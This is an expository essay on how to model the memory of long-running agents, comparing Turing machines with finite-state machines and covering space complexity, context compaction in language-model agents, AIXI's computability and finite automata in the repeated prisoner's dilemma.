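# Unbounded and bounded memory in models of long-running agents

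## Turing machines, finite-state machines and agents that keep running

Computer science has two classical models of a machine with memory. A Turing machine follows a finite set of rules to read and write an unlimited tape. A finite-state machine's whole memory can take only a fixed, finite number of values. Every physical computer has limited storage, but people who write and analyse programs mostly treat it as a Turing machine. This seldom causes trouble for a program that takes an input, computes and stops.

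Agents are harder to model. An agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation, and it may never stop. Agents that run on language models already work for hours at a time, and the record of what they have done soon exceeds what the model can process at once. Researchers disagree about how to model such an agent's memory. Some still use the Turing machine, some insist on finitely many states, and others prefer to ask how much memory each task needs. They share a set of definitions, most of which were developed long before these agents.

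### A tape that never runs out

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person working out a number on paper. Human memory is limited, so the person can be in only finitely many conditions, and everything else has to go on the paper. The machine likewise has a finite number of states, plus a tape of squares that hold one symbol each. It scans one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol fix what happens next: the machine writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the machine consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state s and a transition function

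δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

A machine's configuration at a given moment consists of the symbols on its tape, the position of the scanned square, and its state. Two copies of a machine in the same configuration will behave identically from then on.

Two examples from Turing's 1936 paper show what the tape is for. One machine prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end, using four states and never reading what it has written. Another prints 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 and so on, making each run of ones one longer than the last. It has to keep track of the length of the previous run, which eventually exceeds what any fixed set of states could hold. So it writes temporary marks between the digits, which Turing called rough notes to "assist the memory", and uses them to copy the last run before adding a one. Neither machine halts. Turing treated endless operation as the normal case and called a machine that stops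 producing digits "circular". Machines that halt with an answer became standard only later.

A Turing machine's memory is unbounded, meaning that it is finite at every moment but has no limit fixed in advance. The tape never runs out, but the machine starts with only a finite stretch of it filled in, and after t steps it has visited at most t + 1 squares. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made the same point about an electronic computer with an unlimited store. Only a finite part can have been in use at any one time, and only a finite amount can exist, "but we can imagine more and more being added as required". A device with infinite memory could, for example, hold a real number to all its decimal places at once, which no Turing machine does.

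A Turing machine also has finitely many rules. *Turing Machines*, a set of teaching notes from East Carolina University, explains that nobody could finish building a machine with infinitely many states. Memory that grows with the input therefore has to be on the tape.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Turing machine's tape is assumed to be endless so that the definition of computation isn't too narrow. A function should not count as uncomputable just because the machine ran out of tape. Under this definition, some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Whether a computer with fixed storage still counts as a Turing machine is disputed.

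### Finitely many states

Turing's 1950 paper also describes a very small finite-state machine. A wheel turns a third of the way round every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The wheel's position is the machine's entire memory. A short table gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, and another shows whether the lamp is on.

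*Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) gave the finite-state machine its standard mathematical form. The machine has a finite set of states S, a starting state, and a table of moves M : S × Σ → S that maps the present state and the next input symbol to a new state. It reads a sequence of symbols once, from left to right, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. An agent has to produce an output at every step, but its memory works in the same way.

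Any device that stores n bits fits this description. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the device has 2^n possible configurations. The Manchester computer stored about 165,000 bits in 1950, which by Turing's estimate gave it about 2^165,000 configurations, a number with about 50,000 digits. Turing's wheel has three configurations, so its capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Joining two machines adds their capacities but multiplies their numbers of configurations, so the number of configurations grows much faster than the hardware.

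Finite memory has consequences however large it is. A deterministic machine with n bits and no input must return to an earlier configuration within 2^n steps, and from then on it repeats itself forever. It can print 0 1 0 1 and so on, but not a sequence whose runs keep getting longer. A machine that receives input need not repeat itself, because the next symbol may differ from last time. But if two different pasts leave it in the same state, its later behaviour cannot depend on which of them occurred, and some pasts must share a state once there are more possible pasts than states.

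### Memory as a function of the input

Space complexity is the study of how much memory a computation needs as its input gets longer, which is usually more useful to know than whether memory is unlimited or fixed. *Space Complexity*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, defines the space a Turing machine uses as a function s(n), the largest number of distinct tape squares the machine visits on any input of length n. When the working memory is much smaller than the input, theorists usually put the input on a separate read-only tape and count only the squares on which the machine can write.

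Suppose a machine reads a string of a million zeros and ones once, from start to finish. It needs a single bit of memory to tell whether the number of ones is even, however long the string is. It needs about 20 bits to tell whether there are as many zeros as ones, because it has to keep a running count. It needs 500,000 bits to tell whether the string reads the same backwards, because it has to store the whole first half until the second half arrives.

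The last figure depends heavily on the string going past only once. If the machine can reread the string, it can compare the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, using only a few 20-bit counters to keep its place. But Rabin and Scott showed that a finite-state machine that can move back and forth over its input recognises nothing that a one-way machine cannot, although the one-way machine may need many more states. To recognise more by rereading, a machine needs at least a little memory that grows with the input.

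A Turing machine can also run for far more steps than the number of memory squares it uses. A machine that uses s squares has a number of configurations exponential in s and cannot repeat one if it is going to halt, so it can run for up to about 2^s steps before halting. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any t-step computation on a Turing machine with several tapes can be reproduced in memory proportional to √(t log t). For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 6 million squares, compared with about 25 billion under the best general result of the previous fifty years, t / log t.

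Williams's method saves memory by recomputing the same parts of a calculation many times, which requires access to the original input. An agent that has not kept its observations cannot do this, so the result does not guarantee that an agent can always manage with memory that grows as the square root of its history.

### Agents and their histories

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions that best fit this case. The paper is in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. A history is the alternating sequence of actions and observations that have passed between agent and environment up to the present step. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a function that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for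 each possible next observation.

This definition of an agent sets no limit on memory, because the function receives the entire history at every step. Suppose an agent has 4 possible actions and 8 possible observations. Each step then has 32 possible outcomes, which take 5 bits to record. After t steps there are 32^t possible histories, and a word-for-word record takes 5t bits. That record fills a one-megabyte memory after 1.6 million steps.

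Abel and colleagues therefore define a bounded agent, which has to do its own bookkeeping. It has four parts:

- a finite set S of agent states;
- a starting state s₀;
- an update function u, which computes the new state from the previous state, the latest action and the latest observation;
- a policy π, which turns the current state into probabilities for the next action.

In symbols, s_t = u(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), and the agent draws its next action from π(s_t). Neither function takes the full history as input, so anything the agent still has from step 12 at step 12,000 has passed through 11,988 updates. The agent state is everything the agent carries from one step to the next. This is broader than what people ordinarily call memory, because a learning agent's state includes its learned parameters as well as any stored notes.

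An agent that must compute each state from the one before may need to store much more than the answer it gives. Suppose an agent has to report, after each signal, whether it has received exactly as many red signals as green ones. The answer takes one bit, but the agent can't keep it up to date by storing only that bit. If the answer is currently "no" and a red signal arrives, the new answer depends on the difference between the two counts. The agent therefore has to store that difference, which has no upper limit, so the memory it needs can grow without bound.

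Abel and colleagues study when an agent of this kind has converged. They say their definition covers every agent built so far, including DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and MuZero, which learned chess and Go without being told the rules. Their one reservation is that the update function is deterministic, so the definition as it stands excludes agents that use randomness when updating their state.

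### When the input keeps growing

In a single computation, the length of the input is fixed before the work begins. An engineer can work out the memory s(n) needed for the longest likely input and install that much. A long-running agent has no such maximum n, because its input is its history, which gets longer at every step. Memory as a function of input size therefore becomes memory as a function of time. If the need stays constant, a fixed store is enough forever. If it keeps growing, however slowly, it will eventually exceed any fixed store, but the time this takes varies widely with the rate of growth.

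If an agent only counts its steps, the memory it needs grows slowly, since counting to t takes about log₂ t bits. At a billion steps a second, a 32-bit counter runs through all its 4,294,967,296 values in about 4.3 seconds and then restarts at zero, after which the agent can no longer tell step 5 from step 4,294,967,301. A 64-bit counter at the same speed lasts about 584 years, and one more bit would double that time.

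An agent that keeps a raw record of its observations at one megabyte a second, a plausible rate for compressed video, would have about 31.5 terabytes after a year and more than 18,000 terabytes by the time the 64-bit counter runs out. A third agent might write itself a 100-byte note every minute.

| What the agent keeps | After one hour | After one year | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count of its steps, at a billion a second | 42 bits | 55 bits | 62 bits |
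| A 100-byte note every minute | 6 kilobytes | 53 megabytes | 5.3 gigabytes |
| A raw record at 1 megabyte a second | 3.6 gigabytes | 31.5 terabytes | 3,150 terabytes |

All three needs grow without bound, so in principle no finite machine can meet any of them. This hardly matters for the step counter, because the hardware will fail long before the counter runs out of memory. The notes grow in proportion to time, as the raw record does, but a century of notes fits on a cheap memory card. Whether a finite memory is enough in practice therefore depends on the rate of growth and how long the agent is meant to run, as well as on the shape of the growth curve.

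### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model is a function that maps one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to another. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these usually do not change while an agent is working. The model therefore carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its only record of the past is the text that the surrounding program puts into its input, and the context window limits how many tokens that input can contain. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the program runs. The program sends the model the standing instructions, the user's request and the record so far. The model returns some text and perhaps a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the request, appends the result to the record, and calls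 the model again.

Their example is a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the user asks it to fix an error in one file. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests. The tests print so much output that the agent's accumulated history passes the threshold, and the agent has to replace it with a shorter version. This is called context compaction, and most current agents do it by having the model write a summary. If the summary leaves out the test failures, the agent may never repair them. If it leaves out the decision about the fix, the agent may not apply it.

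This maps fairly directly onto the bounded agent. The model's choice of what to do next corresponds to the policy, and appending and compacting together make up the update function. The agent state consists of the fixed weights and the context, which changes at every step. Even a very large window is a small memory by the standards of computer hardware. Tirmazi and colleagues give the window of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as 1,000,000 tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, and the full window holds at most about 2 megabytes. That is roughly a hundred times the memory of Turing's Manchester machine, and the raw record in the table would fill it in two seconds.

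The remaining part is external storage, which consists of files, databases and other records outside the context window that the agent can read and write. Where it belongs in the model is partly a matter of choice. It can be part of the agent's state, which is then enormous but still finite, or part of the environment, so that opening a file is an action and the file's contents are an observation. If someone keeps adding disks, the storage begins to resemble the unbounded tape of a Turing machine.

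Tirmazi and colleagues point out that agents often save the full transcript of a session in such storage. Agents still compact because the model would have to read the transcript back through its context window, not because the disk lacks room. The paper calculates that if an agent made a fresh summary of an 800,000-token history for each new query, each 100,000-token summary would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and take the model about 26 minutes to write. Most agents therefore continue from the compacted version, and the next compaction starts from that version too.

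## The view that the unbounded model describes real agents

People who model agents as Turing machines know that no real machine has an endless tape. They hold that the Turing machine is still the right model because it describes the program an agent runs, and the program sets no limit on memory. The limit comes from the hardware, which the owner can replace.

### A limited mind with unlimited paper

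In 1936 Turing argued that his machine should have finitely many states and an endless tape, based on what a person does when working out a number by hand. He admitted that any such argument must ultimately appeal to intuition.

The person writes symbols on squared paper. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because among infinitely many some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell them apart. The person can also take in only a fixed number of squares at a glance. Hardly anyone can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so comparing them takes several looks. The person's states of mind must also be finite in number, because among infinitely many some would be so alike that the person would confuse them.

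Turing thought that having a fixed number of states of mind limits what a person can compute very little, because the person can write more symbols on paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind. This works only as long as there is more paper.

Turing then gave a version that avoids states of mind. In it, the person does one step of the calculation, writes a note explaining how to continue, then leaves and forgets all about it. On returning, the person reads the note, does one more step and writes the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine everything that follows. A language-model agent works in much the same way, since the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, but Turing's worker always comes back to a complete set of papers and an agent may not.

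Turing took the same approach to electronic computers in 1950. He asked whether one particular computer could pass for a human in typed conversation if it had enough storage, more speed and a suitable program. He assumed that the enlarged computer would still be the same computer, and the view that the unbounded model describes real agents depends on that assumption.

### Limits in the description and limits in the hardware

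Akhlaghpour defends this view in a more recent essay. Noosphere89 (2025) quoted the essay at length and defended it in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, which started a debate on the online forum LessWrong. A device is Turing-equivalent if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can, and Akhlaghpour argues that ordinary computers qualify. On this account, a system's memory is unbounded if the system's description, meaning its program or table of rules, sets no limit on it, even if physics or the owner's budget does. The tape does not have to be endless, because one can start the machine with a short tape and add a square whenever it reaches the end.

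Akhlaghpour's main example is counting. A program that repeatedly adds one to a number, giving it another digit whenever it needs one, will count as far as the hardware allows, and the same program will count further on a larger computer. A finite-state machine that counts to a thousand needs a separate state for every number from 0 to 1,000. Counting to a million requires a different machine, because the limit is set by the table of rules, which extra hardware does not change.

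Many real programs fail this test. A 32-bit step counter eventually restarts at zero on any computer, however much memory is free. A language model's context window also fails, because the developer fixes its length and adding memory does not extend it. For a language-model agent, the argument therefore has to depend on the surrounding program and its files.

Akhlaghpour also argues that the finite-state machine is as much an idealisation as the Turing machine. In theory it can run forever, but a real one needs energy and will eventually stop. If engineers can be said to have built a finite-state machine when their device draws more energy as it needs it, they can equally be said to have built a Turing machine when their device draws more memory as it needs it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the finite-state model is literally true and the Turing machine a fiction. But a machine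 can run on a steady power supply without ever holding all the energy it will use, while an agent whose memory need keeps growing has to hold all of that memory at once, so it needs an ever larger machine.

Princeton's course notes *5.3 Universality* defend the unbounded model by distinguishing programs from computers. Programmers write Java programs to handle inputs of any length, and a program that runs out of memory on a small laptop can still run on a bigger machine. The notes compare the endless tape to a service contract under which the owner orders more memory when it runs low. This arrangement is quite realistic for some agents. If an agent records one megabyte a second, its operator could keep up for a long time by adding a few hard disks each year.

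### Objections from real computers

On LessWrong, a commenter called jbash rejected Akhlaghpour's argument outright. Every definition of a Turing machine that jbash had seen requires that a program never run out of tape, and no physical computer can guarantee that. The programming language Lisp lets a list grow without limit, but a Lisp program on a real computer will crash once its lists fill the memory. Adding hardware helps only up to a limit, because a processor has a fixed number of address wires. The 6502, an early microprocessor, can address only 65,536 bytes.

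Noosphere89 replied that the definition depends on whether the same code would solve the problem for inputs of every size if memory, time and reliability could grow indefinitely, not on the particular computer running it, and that Lisp programs meet this condition. Noosphere89 had less of an answer about the address wires, offering mainly a guess that machine code uses fixed-size numbers because they are faster, and some examples of x86 processors performing any computation in unusual ways, such as with a single instruction that copies data. jbash answered that any actual x86 chip still has a finite number of wires and registers.

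By Akhlaghpour's own test, jbash is right about this, since the length of an address is part of the processor's description. But address length matters very little on newer machines. A record growing at one megabyte a second would fill the 6502's memory in less than a tenth of a second. A processor with full 64-bit addresses could keep recording at that rate for about 585,000 years.

Physical limits are even more distant, and an agent is far more likely to run out of disk space, money or context window first. Another commenter, β-redex, put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80 and concluded that nobody can ever build a true Turing machine, but a counter needs only 266 bits to count that high. The Princeton notes accept that, given finite size and energy, such machines "only exist in our imagination". They also cite an estimate that the universe can process about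 10^120 bits, and advise readers not to worry about that limit yet.

Much of this disagreement is about words, as Noosphere89 eventually acknowledged. Nobody denied that each computer has a fixed amount of memory at a given moment. jbash applies "Turing-equivalent" to the device with the memory it has now, while Noosphere89 applies it to the device's program together with whatever memory someone might add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) supports jbash's usage, describing digital computers as only approximating Turing's universal machine because people can extend a computer's memory, but not indefinitely.

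In a critique of a computer science textbook, egdaylight distinguishes an engineer who implements a Turing machine on a real computer from a scientist who uses a Turing machine as a mathematical model of a real computer. The engineer mainly wants to know whether the program is correct, and can treat a shortage of memory as a separate problem. The scientist wants to predict what the computer will do, so the model should also predict the shortage. Akhlaghpour's argument is convincing for the engineer, but someone who wants to know how an agent will behave after months of work is in the scientist's position.

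People also disagree about resources. Noosphere89 argued that the unbounded model is valuable because it shows where the bottleneck is. If a program is already correct for inputs of every size, nobody has to invent a new one, and the bottleneck is the energy needed for more memory, time and reliability. Noosphere89 added that the choice of algorithm matters again once efficiency does.

jbash replied that a useful definition of "can" always has to take efficiency into account, because there is little point in saying that we can solve a problem if we have no hope of supplying what it needs. Cryptographers already reason this way. They assume that an attacker cannot perform more than a certain number of operations in the time for which a message must stay secret. jbash also doubted that energy converts so freely, since a huge amount of it in a tiny space makes a black hole and not a computer.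 For agents the point about cost is a strong one. A language-model agent with a saved transcript could in principle summarise all of it afresh for every query. It has the data and the program to do so, but on Tirmazi and colleagues' figures hardly anyone would accept the delay and the expense.

### Halting and the number of states

β-redex had a more mathematical objection. One consequence of Turing's 1936 work is that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever halt. This impossibility disappears if the computer has a fixed memory of n bits. β-redex proved that such a computer either halts within 2^n steps or repeats itself forever, because by then it has run out of new configurations. To find out whether it halts, one only has to run it for that long. β-redex concluded that a real computer is a finite-state machine and is not Turing-equivalent.

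Noosphere89 replied that the unbounded model is meant for the case in which memory can grow. The proof is correct, but jbash's rule about resources also counts against it. A computer with only 100 bits of memory, running at a billion steps a second, would take about 40 trillion years to run 2^100 steps. If "can" has to take resources into account, nobody can decide halting for a laptop this way.

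The proof also assumes a computer that receives no input, whereas an agent receives a new observation at every step. A more useful question about an agent is whether any sequence of observations could lead it to a particular state, such as one in which it deletes a customer's files. If the agent has finitely many states, searching all of them would answer this question, but the search would be just as slow.

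These enormous numbers are also the basis of an argument for the unbounded model. According to O'Reilly's textbook *Computer Science*, a finite-state description of a computer with one gigabyte of memory would need more than 2^1,000,000,000 states. That number has about 301 million digits. Nobody could write out a table of these states, and it would explain nothing if they did. One extra bit of memory would double the table's length. A short program can describe what the same computer does on a task, and the description still holds after someone installs more memory.

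This is a good argument against listing the states, but a finite-state model does not require a list. β-redex described the whole computer in a line, as n bits and a function that turns each configuration into the next. One can also take a short program and add that it has only eight billion bits of memory. This describes a finite-state machine in just a few more words than the program itself. A defender of the unbounded model can fairly answer that the program still provides nearly all of the explanation. That is true until the memory is almost full, when the limit starts to matter.

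β-redex in fact agreed that Turing machines are useful for thinking about real computers, and suggested a simpler reason. Most real problems fit into the available memory, and it is easy to predict which ones will not. Prediction is harder for an agent, because much of what fills its memory comes from outside, like the long test output in Tirmazi and colleagues' coding session.

### AIXI and ideals that can be approximated

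Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how ideal ones would behave, goes further than any of this. One of its central models is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define it as a function from the entire history to the next action. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over a vast class of possible ones:

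ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e ‖ a).

Here ν(e ‖ a) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e in response to the actions a, and w_ν is the weight that AIXI gives to that environment before it has seen anything. The class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI considers all possible future actions and percepts and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Everything that has happened so far affects the probabilities of what comes next, because AIXI never discards any of its history.

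AIXI is incomputable, so no computer could run it, even with unlimited memory. Its defenders treat it as an ideal for real agents to approximate. Leike and Hutter point out that some ideals can't be approximated, so they require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable. Leike keeps this requirement in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

A function f is limit computable if there is a program φ that takes the input x and a number k, always finishes, and gives answers that approach f(x) as k grows:

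lim φ(x, k) = f(x) as k → ∞.

One can stop such a program at any time and get a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the right one if the program has run for long enough, but there may be no way to tell whether it has. For example, one can test whether a program halts by running it for k steps and answering "yes" if it has halted and "no" if it has not. For every program, this answer is correct from some k onwards. But as long as the answer is "no", nobody knows whether it will change.

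AIXI does not meet this condition, and Leike and Hutter give two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and no finite amount of calculation may be enough to show that the two values are equal and not just very close. Second, Hutter's usual definition of expected reward, when applied to an agent with no fixed lifetime, assumes that the agent survives forever. To handle ties, Leike and Hutter accept any policy whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best. They also replace the usual definition with one that works forward a step at a time. With both changes, they obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI. Their paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds a limit-computable agent that explores, and whose average shortfall from the best possible expected reward shrinks to zero over time.

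Part of Leike and Hutter's analysis closely resembles Akhlaghpour's point about counting. If AIXI lives for only m steps, there are finitely many policies that differ within its lifetime. A finite table can hold the best of them, so for any single m the best policy is computable, even if nobody knows which table is right. Leike and Hutter do not consider this a meaningful result, so they ask how hard it is to compute the best policy when m is an input and one program has to work for every lifetime.

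Even a limit-computable version of AIXI is far from an agent that someone could build. The approximating program runs on a Turing machine and may use more and more tape as k grows, and there is no general way to calculate how large k has to be. An agent with a fixed memory must stop somewhere, and its designer cannot tell from the theorem how good the chosen action is at that point. The theorem does show that computers can approach the modified AIXI, which is what its defenders need, but it gives no reason to think that a particular bounded agent behaves much like it. Some work in agent foundations starts instead from policies with finitely many states, and Orseau and Ring have studied AIXI-like agents whose memory the environment can alter.

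### Running out of memory in mid-run

When a program runs out of memory, Akhlaghpour's remedy is to run the same code on a computer with more memory. This works for a program that factorises a number, because the number is still available and the first run changed nothing else. An agent that fills its memory at step 12,000 can't go back to step 1, because it has already sent emails and edited files, and it won't receive the same observations again.

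The operator may be able to pause the agent, copy everything it has stored to a larger computer and let it continue, in which case the unbounded model remains accurate. But someone has to notice in time that memory is running out and pay for the larger computer. The limit also has to be in the hardware, since copying a language-model agent to a bigger server does not lengthen its context window.

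If an agent's memory is full and nobody adds more, the agent still has to do something next. A Turing machine has no rule for this situation because its tape always has another square. A real agent may crash, delete its oldest records, or replace them with a summary. Agents that differ in this way can run identical programs until their memory is full, and the unbounded model represents them all as the same agent.

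## The view that real agents have finitely many states

An agent's memory limit affects what it does when its memory is full, so some researchers include the limit in their models. Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning researchers have described environments in detail but largely ignored the agent. They think a theory of agents should start from the fact that every agent built so far runs on a computer with finite capacity.

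People who prefer the Turing machine accept all this but doubt that it matters, so the case for finitely many states rests on what the assumption changes. Limiting the number of states lets one prove things about an agent that are false without the limit, and it sometimes changes which action is rational. The finite model also gives up little generality, because one can leave the number of states as a variable, prove a result for every value, and see what happens as the number grows.

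### Why a closed system repeats itself

β-redex's argument that a computer with n bits must either halt or repeat itself applies to any closed system, meaning one that nothing enters from outside. If the system is deterministic, each of its 2^n configurations has exactly one successor. After 2^n steps it has been through 2^n + 1 of them, counting the one it started in, so at least two must be the same. Call these c_i and c_j, with i earlier than j. The same configuration always has the same successor, so c_{i+1} equals c_{j+1}, c_{i+2} equals c_{j+2}, and so on without end. From step i onwards the system goes round a cycle of at most j − i steps.

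For example, a three-bit machine can hold a number from 0 to 7. Suppose that at each step it squares the number, adds one, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 0, it moves to 1, 2 and 5, then alternates between 2 and 5 forever, so it uses only four of its eight configurations.

An agent and a finite environment may together form a closed system, even though the agent alone does not. Neyman applies the proof in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* to finite-state machines that play a game against each other. Each machine receives the other's moves as input, but the number of joint configurations is only the product of the two machines' numbers of states. Two machines with 100 states each must therefore start repeating themselves within 10,000 rounds.

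The proof fails if the observations come from a source without such a limit. For example, an agent with two states can repeat the last bit it received, and if it receives the binary digits of π, its output will never settle into a cycle.

Finite memory still limits how many pasts an agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent with 10 bits of memory watches a series of coin tosses and must then recite them. It has 1,024 states, and each state leads to one recital. After 11 tosses there are 2,048 possible sequences, so the agent can recite at most half of them correctly. After 20 tosses it can recite at most one sequence in 1,024 correctly. A better way of encoding the tosses would not help, because the limit depends only on the number of states, whatever they represent.

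### Behaviours that need only finitely many states

An agent rarely has to reproduce its whole past, and many tasks require it to distinguish far fewer pasts. A deterministic behaviour is a rule that assigns a sequence of actions to every sequence of observations. A finite-state agent that takes one action per observation can produce such a behaviour if and only if later observations never change earlier actions and the possible pasts fall into finitely many classes. Two pasts belong to the same class if the rule requires the same actions after them whatever the agent observes next.

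The agent has one state for each class. If two pasts are in the same class, they are still in the same class after the same new observation, so the agent can determine its next state from its current state and the new observation, without the past itself.

Suppose an agent must output 1 until it has seen two ones in a row, and 0 from then on. Its possible input histories fall into three classes: those that already contain two ones in a row, those that don't but end in a one, and all the rest. Three states are therefore enough, however long the agent runs.

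Now suppose an agent must output 1 exactly when the total number of ones it has received is a perfect square. Totals of 10 and 13 need different states, because six more ones turn 10 into 16, which is a square, and 13 into 19, which is not. The same is true of any two different totals. Because the gaps between squares keep growing, adding enough ones can always turn the smaller total into a square while the larger falls short of the next square. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no finite-state agent can follow this rule forever.

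*Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* gives the example of a player who defects whenever the other player has defected more often than cooperated. No finite-state machine can play this strategy, although it takes only a few lines of code. Critics see such examples as a reason not to use finite-state models. A real computer, however, has limited memory for storing the difference between the two counts. With a 64-bit counter, the program would play correctly for centuries, even at a billion rounds a second. It would eventually fail, as the finite-state result implies, but that result doesn't help predict how the program will play this year.

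### Cooperation between players who cannot count

Finite memory can also change what it is rational to do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs:

| A player who | earns, if the other cooperates | earns, if the other defects |
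|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| defects | 3 | 0 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. Suppose both players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 can't change that, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 0, although each would have earned 200 if both had always cooperated.

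Game theorists model a player with limited memory as a finite-state machine, called an automaton. A machine that always cooperates needs one state, and one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move, needs two.

The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th, which earns 201. An automaton needs 100 states to do this. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round, so the automaton's input never changes, and it can keep track of the round only through its own state. If a state occurred twice within the 100 rounds, the automaton would repeat the moves that followed the first occurrence and so defect before round 100.

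An automaton with 99 states can delay its first defection until round 99 at the latest. It earns 3 there, but tit-for-tat defects in round 100, so the total is 199. Defecting earlier and then returning to cooperation is worse, because it earns 3 and then −1 in two rounds that would otherwise have earned 4. A second defection in the last round could recover only 1 of that loss. If both players have at least 2 and fewer than 100 states, neither can gain by abandoning tit-for-tat, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains the general result in the same way, because reasoning backwards from the last round relies on strategies that neither player can carry out. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

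Counting to 100 takes only seven bits, so this example depends on very small memories. Neyman's original result, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also covers players who can count to the end. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. The players choose their automata at random, with fixed probabilities. If a million rounds is enough for k = 3, the permitted sizes run from 100 states to 10^18. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games. The extension applies to a sequence of games numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided that the number of rounds and the sizes of both automata are at least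 n, and that the size of at least one automaton grows more slowly than exponentially with n.

These equilibria are fragile. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, models of this kind usually produce cooperation by making the pattern of play so complicated that a player needs all its computing power to follow it, and any noise makes the pattern collapse. Tit-for-tat is fragile too. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2.

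Neyman shows that when every automaton is exponentially large in the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for players without any limit. To play any strategy for 100 rounds, an automaton needs at most one state for each possible sequence of the other player's moves so far, or 2^100 − 1 states. A computer can keep track of which state it is in with 100 bits, which fit in 13 bytes. Modern computers can easily keep count of the rounds, so memory limits are no reason to expect two of them to cooperate for 100 rounds.

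The results are more relevant when the game has far more rounds than the players have bits of memory. Adding memory while the length of the game stays fixed eventually makes mutual defection the only equilibrium outcome, whereas lengthening the game while memory stays fixed makes cooperation possible. The unbounded model describes only players whose memory outgrows the game, so it does not describe an agent that keeps running with a fixed memory.

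Finite memory also makes a player predictable, but an opponent needs far more memory to exploit this. Neyman describes results by Ben-Porath on games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with m states can choose a random sequence of m moves and repeat it forever. An opponent with exponentially more states can find the cycle and win from then on, but an opponent with fewer states than that gains almost nothing from its extra memory. To exploit a player with 10 bits of memory, or 1,024 states, the opponent would need somewhat more than 1,000 bits.

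### When every state has a cost

Rubinstein lets players use as many states as they like but assumes that they slightly prefer to use fewer. Each player therefore seeks the highest average payoff and, among the machines that achieve it, chooses the smallest. The game has no last round. Without the preference for fewer states, constant cooperation would be easy to sustain, because each player could cooperate until the other defected and then defect forever.

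The fee undermines that arrangement because neither player enters its punishment state while both cooperate, so each can save money by removing it. Once a player cannot punish, the other gains by defecting. Rubinstein proved that constant cooperation cannot be a solution of this game. Either both players always defect, or they take turns exploiting each other. For example, each player can defect until the other has cooperated once, then cooperate once itself, and start again. If one player starts by defecting and the other by cooperating, both earn an average of 1. Each player regularly uses both of its states, so the threat to keep defecting adds nothing to the fee.

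This result depends on letting the players replace their machines during the game. If they had to choose their machines at the start and keep them, they could begin by punishing each other, which uses the punishing state, and then cooperate forever. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analysed this version in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*.

Reducing players' payoffs for using memory can also favour cooperation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) considers a game with a known last round in which players value later payoffs less. If they discount the future enough, defecting at the end gains them less than they lose by keeping track of the round number, so tit-for-tat is a sensible choice. This holds only if there is no such loss for the single bit that tit-for-tat uses. Otherwise a player facing tit-for-tat would do better by always cooperating, which takes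 no memory. The effect of finite memory on cooperation therefore depends on whether memory is capped or its use reduces payoffs, and on the rest of the game.

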